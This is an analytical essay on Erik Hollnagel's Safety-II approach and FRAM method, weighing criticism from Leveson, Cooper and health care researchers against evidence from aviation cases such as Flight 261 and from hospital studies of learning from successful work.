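The case fits Hollnagel's ideas about trade-offs well. Longer maintenance intervals save time and money, and lengthening each interval makes lengthening the other more dangerous. But it is a poor example of an accident that nobody can trace to a component, because investigators traced this one to the threads of a nut. They also explained in ordinary causal language how the two longer intervals combined. Even Woltjer and Hollnagel include "inadequate maintenance" and "negligent safety culture" among the variations that combined, and both are failures of the kind investigators look for under Safety-I.

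### Leveson's criticism of FRAM

Leveson argues that FRAM produces only a specification of a system, not an analysis. In engineering, a specification describes a system, and engineers then analyze that description to work out something about the system, such as how it could become dangerous. FRAM's diagrams closely resemble those of SADT, a technique from the 1960s that engineers have used mainly for fairly simple business and manufacturing processes. Ale and colleagues describe FRAM's diagrams as a simplified version of SADT, and say that analysts would need to add a simulator to get numbers from them.

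FRAM is also hard to apply to large systems. Leveson's team once specified an aircraft collision-avoidance system and found that it had at least 10⁴⁰ possible states. Nobody could examine that many one by one, and FRAM lacks the mathematical foundation needed to analyze them any other way.

She also points out that dividing work into functions is a form of decomposition, which Hollnagel says cannot work for socio-technical systems. The criticism is fair because, although FRAM divides a system by activity rather than by part, the analyst still has to identify the functions and know how they connect. Any interaction that nobody thought of will be missing from the diagram.

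Published examples of FRAM applied to complex real systems do exist, though she says she could find none. Besides the work on Flight 261, Nouvel, Travadel and Hollnagel (2007), in *Introduction of the Concept of Functional Resonance*, applied the idea to a near-accident in aviation. She also suggests that FRAM is limited to human operators, but Woltjer and Hollnagel covered technical and organisational functions too. These examples show that people can use the method on real events, but not that it finds dangers other methods miss.

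### Whether success and failure arise in the same way

Leveson finds it hard to understand how things could happen "in the same way, regardless of the outcome". If two events happened in exactly the same way, they would have the same result. A driver who avoids a collision by braking in time has acted differently from one who doesn't brake in time and crashes.

This defeats the claim, taken literally. Hollnagel's slides contain a better version, that accidents are more likely to come from usual actions under unusual conditions than from unusual actions under usual conditions. The Tenerife collision supports him. Ale and colleagues list several contributing circumstances, including the diversion of aircraft to a small airfield, a large difference in experience between pilots, controllers with limited English, and a take-off in poor visibility. Airlines and airports routinely coped with each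 of these.

Leveson describes a hospital case that also fits. A nurse did not give a patient a drug before surgery, and the patient suffered harm. The nurse had never given the drug in similar cases, and leaving it out had never mattered. But this operation was new to the hospital and required the drug. Nobody had told the nurse, the usual handover with the doctor did not cover the drug, and the electronic record did not specify who should give it. To prevent a recurrence, the hospital had to find out what was different this time, and describing the nurse's normal routine would not have been enough.

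Hollnagel's claim also leaves out how often each outcome follows. Most drunk drivers get home safely, yet drinking makes a crash more likely. Ale and colleagues say investigators need to know whether a departure from the rules is more common among people who have accidents than among those who do not. If Frankfurt's controllers shorten their calls more often before incidents than on uneventful days, the habit may be dangerous even though it nearly always works. If they shorten them equally often, it probably adds little risk.

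### Constraint, damping and violations

EUROCONTROL concludes that constraining performance variability is "counterproductive", because the constraints that prevent failures also interfere with successful work. Yet Hollnagel also says that people achieve safety by controlling variability through "monitoring and damping". He partly reconciles the two positions in his 2008 paper, where he says managers should watch how work varies, intervene when the variation threatens to get out of control, and encourage it when it helps, rather than impose fixed limits on all work.

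A constraint can be worthwhile even if it prevents some successes. Leveson gives the example of locked cockpit doors, which keep attackers out. In the Germanwings crash, a co-pilot used the lock to keep the captain out and deliberately flew into a mountain, but Leveson considers such cases much less likely than those in which a locked door is needed. Constraints can also increase success. Ale and colleagues recall that blacksmiths made each nut to fit a particular bolt until Joseph Whitworth standardised screw threads in the nineteenth century, which made the parts interchangeable.

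Flight 261 is an argument for constraint in some situations. The stabilizer jammed during the climb, and the crew flew the aircraft by hand for almost two hours. They decided to divert to Los Angeles, although the airline's dispatchers seemed to want them to continue to San Francisco. The NTSB called the diversion "prudent and appropriate". But the crew also engaged the autopilot against company procedures and tried the trim motor, which moves the stabilizer, more often than the checklist called for. One attempt freed the jam and sent the aircraft into a dive. The pilots recovered, but about ten minutes later the aircraft went into a second dive from which they could not recover.

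The board could not determine how much the use of the motor had contributed to the accident. It still asked the regulator to have airlines instruct pilots to complete only the relevant checklist if the aircraft was controllable, and to attempt no other corrective actions. It feared that "improvised troubleshooting" could make the problem worse. The board praised one of the crew's adjustments and wanted to forbid others, so treating variability as generally good or bad would not have helped much.

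Karanikas, in an otherwise favourable review, asks where exceptional violations fit into the theory and whether Safety-II can predict unsafe acts. EUROCONTROL says that people should not interpret variability negatively as "violations" or "non-compliance". That advice is sensible for a shortened greeting on a busy frequency, but the Germanwings co-pilot was not adjusting his work to get the job done. A driver who daydreams and fails to brake, an example Leveson uses, is not adjusting either. The 2008 paper counts lapses of attention as variability, so it can include the daydreamer. But then some variability is not adjustment, and the reasons for valuing adjustment do not apply to it.

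Ale and colleagues have a more practical answer. If people must break rules to keep a system running, its managers should ask whether the design and the rules still suit the work, then change the design, change the rules or enforce the existing ones. Leaving the conflict unresolved is risky because rule-breaking spreads. For example, if managers keep postponing the painting of a white storage tank, everyone eventually gets used to it being brown.

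### Safety-III and the limits of design

Leveson calls her alternative Safety-III. Its basic assumption is that accidents happen when a system does not adequately control its hazards. Engineers should therefore design the whole system, including its management and regulation, so that normal human variation stays within safe bounds. If someone goes outside them, the design should still prevent harm. For example, Leveson recommends giving hospital tubes for drugs, oxygen and nutrition different connectors, so that a nurse who hurries or varies other parts of the task still cannot attach one to the wrong line.

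She agrees that people must deal with events the designers did not foresee, but says they can do so only if the design lets them. Drawing on Rasmussen, she sets three requirements: operators must be able to tell that something is wrong, get accurate information while there is still time to act, and have a way to intervene. At the Fukushima nuclear plant, the tsunami flooded electrical equipment in the basement, and the operators lost their instruments and the power they needed. They were highly trained and tried to respond, but flexibility could not replace the equipment.

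Resilience engineers reply that every design is incomplete. In the 2008 paper, Hollnagel accepts that engineers should design technology in detail and remove hazards where they can. But he argues that this is not enough, because people and organisations do not behave like machines and conditions keep changing, so safety by design also needs safety by management. Leveson concedes much of this when she writes that "resilience will always be limited" and that it may not always be possible to design for the unforeseen. She and the resilience engineers still disagree, mostly about how much engineers can foresee.

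Ale and colleagues add a reason to favour design when there is a choice. Engineers who expect operators to cope with whatever happens may stop looking for dangers they could have removed. The crew of Flight 261 could not repair the threads after they gave way, but a fail-safe mechanism might have saved the aircraft. But the airline's checklists were also incomplete. They did not tell pilots with a jammed stabilizer to land at the nearest suitable airport, so the crew had to make that decision themselves.

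## Managing safety by what goes right: methods and evidence

Hollnagel wants organisations to measure safety by what goes right and to learn from ordinary work as well as from accidents. His measure does not work as he states it. His advice about learning is more promising, but researchers have mostly tested it by asking staff what they think of it.

### Counting successes

Safety-I measures safety by counting what goes wrong, so a perfectly safe organisation would have nothing to count. The organisational theorist Karl Weick called safety "a dynamic non-event" because people work hard to make sure nothing happens. Hollnagel objects in his slides that nobody can observe or measure a non-event. He prefers to look for things that go right, and writes that "the more there are, the safer the system is".

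Hollnagel's figures for Frankfurt Airport can be used to test this. In 2011 the airport had 490,007 take-offs and landings and 11 runway incursions, cases where an aircraft, vehicle or person was wrongly on a runway. Under Safety-I a manager counts 11 failures, while under Safety-II a manager who treats every other take-off and landing as a success counts 489,996 successes.

Another airport with the same traffic but 22 incursions would have 489,985 successes. It would do worse on both measures, but the difference is harder to see in the count of successes. Twice as many incursions lower that count by only 0.002 per cent, which would be hard to notice beside an ordinary yearly change in traffic.

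If Frankfurt's traffic doubled and the rate of incursions per flight stayed the same, the airport would have 22 incursions and 979,992 successes. It would seem twice as safe if judged by the number of successes and half as safe if judged by the number of failures, although the risk per flight would not have changed.

A rate avoids this problem, and Hollnagel's slides include one called "relative safety", the number of adverse outcomes divided by the number of events. He points out that it improves if adverse outcomes decrease or events increase. More events also mean higher productivity. But extra events improve the rate only if they go better than the existing ones. Even then, adverse outcomes can increase while the rate improves. If Frankfurt doubled its traffic and had 20 incursions, its rate would fall from 2.24 to 2.04 per 100,000 while the number of incursions nearly doubled. Safety-I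 also uses rates already, such as the accidents per flight that aviation authorities publish.

Rae reaches a similar conclusion from the book's wording, saying on The Safety of Work that Hollnagel's two definitions, taken literally, are "the same damn definition", and that Safety-II is really a different approach to preventing accidents. For example, good visibility and responsive controls help people drive well, while airbags protect them in a crash. Provan finds even this distinction hard to maintain, because good visibility also prevents crashes.

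### Leveson's objections to learning from success

In the Frankfurt calculation, every event is either a success or a failure, but Leveson points out that one event can be both. A chemical plant may meet its daily quota while polluting its surroundings, and raising output may also increase the pollution. A hospital that increases its profits by employing fewer nurses has also made something go right, but its patients are probably less safe.

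Hollnagel could reply that production that poisons a river is not a success. *The Emperor has no clothes* (Cooper, 2020) quotes his definition, which counts only "intended and acceptable outcomes" as successes. But then a manager has to decide which harms are unacceptable before counting successes, and safety engineers already start by deciding which harms to prevent.

Leveson also argues that success makes people overconfident. After a long period without accidents, they conclude that the risk has fallen, when only their perception of it has changed. They may then take more chances. Hospitals used the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, hundreds of times before it gave a patient a massive overdose. The machine had a design flaw, and its operators had gradually changed how they used it.

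A long run of successes is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If a nurse skips a check 100 times and nobody comes to harm, the true risk could still be 3 per cent each time, because a risk that high would produce 100 harmless cases in a row about one time in twenty. Ruling out a risk of one in 500,000 with the same confidence would take about 1.5 million harmless cases.

Hollnagel's slides list three conditions for learning from events: the events must happen often, they must resemble one another, and people must get feedback on whether they drew the right lesson. Everyday work meets the first two conditions but gives poor feedback about rare harms. Researchers who study it can learn how people do a job, but usually not how dangerous their way of doing it is.

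### The book's practical advice

Hollnagel mainly suggests interviewing frontline workers about their ordinary work. Darby quotes sample questions from the book, including "What do you do if something unexpected happens?" and "How often do you change the way you work?" Hollnagel expects people to be less defensive when discussing work that went well than when discussing an accident.

Hollnagel recommends a similar approach to accidents, in which investigators first describe how the work normally succeeds and then look for variations that could have led to a loss of control. Leveson quotes this advice but cannot see why investigators would spend time describing normal work, since she says they already know how things go right. Investigators do not always know this about hospitals, though they may about car brakes. *Strategies and tools to learn from work that goes well* (Birkeli, Lindahl and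 colleagues, 2025) describes a study of a large London health trust's investigation reports on "never events", which are serious incidents that hospitals should always be able to prevent. One of the reports' main weaknesses was that the investigators had not understood or described how staff actually did the work. The researchers also found 144 mismatches in the reports, some of them signs of wider problems such as staff shortages. The investigators had proposed no action on just under half of these mismatches.

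Hollnagel also advises safety managers to choose which events to study by frequency rather than severity. He argues that a small improvement in everyday work may matter more than a large improvement in exceptional situations, and that its effects are easier to measure. His advice has the same weakness as the accident pyramid.

The slides also present spending on safety under Safety-II as an investment in productivity, because safety and the core business help each other rather than compete for resources as they do under Safety-I. This is plausible for a hospital that stores its equipment where nurses can find it quickly. It is not true of the incompatible tube connectors that Leveson recommends. Universal connectors are cheaper and more efficient, so a manager who judged safety spending by productivity alone would buy them instead.

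### The 2018 sequel

In *Safety-II in Practice*, Hollnagel concentrated on four abilities rather than on counts. These "resilience potentials" are the abilities to respond, monitor, learn and anticipate. *The problem with making Safety-II work in healthcare* (Verhagen, de Vos and colleagues, 2022) illustrates them with a hospital during the COVID-19 pandemic. The hospital monitors how many patients have the virus and how many staff are off sick. It responds by changing work schedules and moving non-urgent services elsewhere. It anticipates by forecasting how rising infections will affect its capacity, and it learns by reviewing how it coped with earlier waves.

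An organisation can assess its potentials with the Resilience Analysis Grid, which Hollnagel published in 2011. The grid suits his definition of Safety-II as an "ability" better than counting outcomes does, because a hospital's results in any one year depend on luck as well as on how well prepared it is. But patients benefit only if hospitals with strong potentials harm fewer people.

Australian construction companies have used similar measures since 1994. These "positive performance indicators" track what a company does to manage safety rather than how many people it injures. According to Cooper, researchers have rarely found reliable links between these indicators and safety outcomes.

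### Evidence from health care

Birkeli and colleagues reviewed the tools that health care staff use to learn from work that goes well. They searched the literature up to February 2023, screened 5,298 records and found 22 suitable articles, which described 16 tools. Five of the articles contained no empirical research. The other 17 came from seven high-income countries, with nine from the United Kingdom. None of the 22 dealt with primary care. The reviewers left out FRAM because others had already reviewed it.

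Most of the studies measured effects on staff, or whether a tool helped researchers understand everyday work. The most studied tool is Learning from Excellence, which began at Birmingham Children's Hospital. Staff report a colleague's good work, much as they might report an incident, and a small team reviews each report for lessons. In the hospital's survey, 93 per cent of respondents agreed that this could improve morale and 87 per cent that it could improve care. When a French children's hospital tried it, 88 per cent of respondents agreed that stress in emergencies had decreased, but none of the changes was statistically significant. Staff evidently like the programme, which is a benefit in itself, but the Birmingham survey did not measure whether care improved.

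Only a few studies used objective measures. In a British children's intensive care unit, staff who prescribed antibiotics especially well received excellence reports, and some also had a short interview about what they had done. The unit's use of antimicrobial drugs fell by 6.5 per cent, and of the antibiotic meropenem by 17.6 per cent. These figures measure treatment, so they don't show whether patients came to less harm.

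A British acute medical unit came closer to measuring harm. Its staff discussed a "save of the month", asked what had made the care work, and tried to make those conditions more common. The review reports that the rate of cardiac arrests fell from 4.3 per 100 to 1.1 per 1,000, which would be a fall of 97 per cent, but describes it as more than 50 per cent. One of the units is probably a misprint, and if both figures have the same unit, the fall was 74 per cent. Staff also discussed and tested safety improvements at daily briefings, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall came from studying successes.

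Birkeli and colleagues rated most of the qualitative and quantitative studies highly, but six of the seven mixed-methods studies did not meet the quality criteria. They concluded that researchers should measure whether the tools make patients safer.

### Daily huddles on a neonatal ward

Hollnagel helped to develop one of the methods in the review. *Experience of learning from everyday work in daily safety huddles* (Wahl, Stenmarker and Ros, 2022) describes its introduction at a 16-bed neonatal unit in Jönköping, Sweden. From October 2018, staff met in the afternoon for five to ten minutes to discuss questions such as "How have we succeeded today?" Hollnagel attended one of the early meetings.

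The researchers sent staff the same 11 questions about safety culture four times between October 2018 and December 2020. They received 151 responses, with response rates between 44 and 59 per cent, and also interviewed 14 people. Most answers did not change, but staff became less likely to agree with "I point out when I think something is about to go wrong" between October 2019 and December 2020. With 11 questions, one such result could easily be due to chance. The unit also changed managers and went through the pandemic in this period, and the study had no comparison ward.

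The interviews help explain why so little changed. Staff valued the meetings in general, but took things that went well for granted and found it hard to learn from them. One recalled that the group had praised itself for covering one another's coffee breaks, and said there were "no real learning opportunities". Most of the learning came from things that had gone wrong. In one success for the meetings, the group discussed a mistake with a drug that came in two dilutions, and a nurse later caught a similar mistake before anyone gave the drug.

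A few staff felt that the emphasis on success discouraged criticism. One wrote in 2020 that "no one dared to say anything that was negative", although others blamed the ward's general atmosphere. The unit also never fully carried out the plan, as it cut the meetings from daily to twice a week and did not hold all of those. The study is therefore better evidence that the method is hard to use than that it fails when staff use it properly.

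### Why hospitals find Safety-II hard to use

Verhagen and colleagues are sympathetic to Safety-II, but they found few studies that developed an intervention based on it and tested the results. Researchers have used FRAM, for example, to describe work in many hospitals, but they often struggle to show that the work improved afterwards. The FRAM handbook does not explain how to "dampen" variability except by constraining people in the old way.

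Measurement is another obstacle. Verhagen and colleagues think it paradoxical to judge Safety-II by the number of adverse events, since that is a Safety-I measure. They suggest borrowing from education, where teachers assess competence through portfolios and reflection. This would help a hospital find out whether its staff are learning, but the hospital would still have to count adverse events, because patients want to avoid harm whichever approach it takes.

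Verhagen and colleagues also reinterpret some well-known successes, such as the Keystone project in Michigan, which reduced bloodstream infections from catheters with the help of a checklist and a supply cart. They suggest that the project worked partly because local teams adapted the checklist and redesigned their daily work, as Safety-II recommends. They may be right, but a checklist against infection is also a typical Safety-I measure, so the project's success does not support one theory over the other.

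Their practical suggestions are modest and sensible. A hospital can use incident reports to find an urgent problem, such as managing medication before surgery, and then study how staff normally deal with it. Doctors who meet to discuss deaths and complications can also discuss patients who recovered as expected.

### The argument over incident reports

In 2018 a health policy journal published several commentaries on whether hospitals should adopt Safety-II. Carson-Stevens, Donaldson and Sheikh (2018), in *The Rise of Patient Safety-II*, argued for continuing to learn from incidents. They conceded that hospitals had spent heavily on patient safety and that few evaluations had found convincing reductions in harm. They blamed the lack of improvement on how little hospitals do with their incident reports, many of which nobody has analysed. They added that ignoring a patient's account of being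 harmed is disrespectful.

Their best evidence is a randomised trial of PINCER, a programme in which pharmacists use computer searches to find and correct risky prescriptions in general practices. The trial found that PINCER reduced medication errors and was cost-effective. The review by Birkeli and colleagues contains no evidence of this quality for Safety-II.

*A Safety-II Perspective on Organisational Learning in Healthcare Organisations* (Sujan, 2018) was more pessimistic about incident reports. England's national reporting system had collected over 4 million of them since 2003, compared with about 1.25 million in an American aviation system that began in 1976. Yet there was little evidence that care had become safer. Staff told Sujan that their reports "disappeared into a black hole". He has instead asked staff about their daily "hassles" and how they work around them, which avoids discussing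 error and blame. But he too acknowledged a lack of rigorous evidence that Safety-II improves safety.

Carson-Stevens and colleagues also doubted that hospitals which cannot analyse their failures could analyse their far more numerous successes. But a hospital does not need to study every success. Researchers at three British teaching hospitals asked staff just two questions while they carried out blood transfusions: what they had done about a recent difficulty, and how much their manager had supported them. The answers showed that staff often could not fix understaffing or faulty technology, so they adapted other parts of the work. More thorough methods take longer. In two other British studies, researchers observed staff for between 60 and 104 hours.

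Both commentaries ended up recommending learning from both adverse events and good care. Carson-Stevens and colleagues wanted reporting systems to include excellent care, and Sujan accepted that learning from adverse events can be useful.

### Cooper's critique

Cooper's criticism is much harsher and deals mainly with workplace safety. He argues that no published, peer-reviewed evidence supports Safety-II or two related movements, Safety Differently and Human and Organizational Performance. He cites a review of 472 works on resilience engineering that reported none with a demonstrated effect on safety performance. Another review, of 46 works on safety management, found quantitative studies of its usefulness "entirely missing".

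There is some evidence for Safety-II, from British hospital studies of cardiac arrests and antibiotics published in 2017 and 2019, so the claim that there is none is too strong. But the studies were small, and Cooper is right that supporters have promoted the ideas far beyond what anyone has tested. He also points out that companies usually apply the new ideas through familiar methods, such as briefings before a job. If injuries then fall, nobody can tell whether the ideas or the briefings caused the drop.

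Some of Cooper's other arguments are poor. He calculates that if only 99.9 per cent of America's 125 million workers had remained unharmed in 2019, 125,000 could have died instead of 5,333, and concludes that focusing on failures is worthwhile. But Hollnagel does not suggest that anyone should be satisfied with 99.9 per cent. Cooper also treats fishing captains who stay out in dangerous weather as an example of resilience engineering, although they are not following any method that Hollnagel recommends. And because he criticises three movements together, he faults Safety-II for the "safety anarchists" of Sidney Dekker, who founded Safety Differently.

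### Adoption by institutions

Cooper complains that regulators in Australia, Britain, the Netherlands and New Zealand have taken up these ideas without evidence that they reduce injuries. In aviation, EUROCONTROL has promoted the ideas in its white paper, and the Flight Safety Foundation now lists "Learning From All Operations" among its resources. According to Sujan, Learning from Excellence was already gaining popularity in Britain's National Health Service in 2018.

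Leveson nevertheless says that few organisations practise Safety-II, and that government health agencies are more likely to use a rival theory about "high reliability organisations". Institutions can easily endorse Safety-II without changing what they require. Verhagen and colleagues note that health regulators still expect hospitals to focus their investigations on adverse events.
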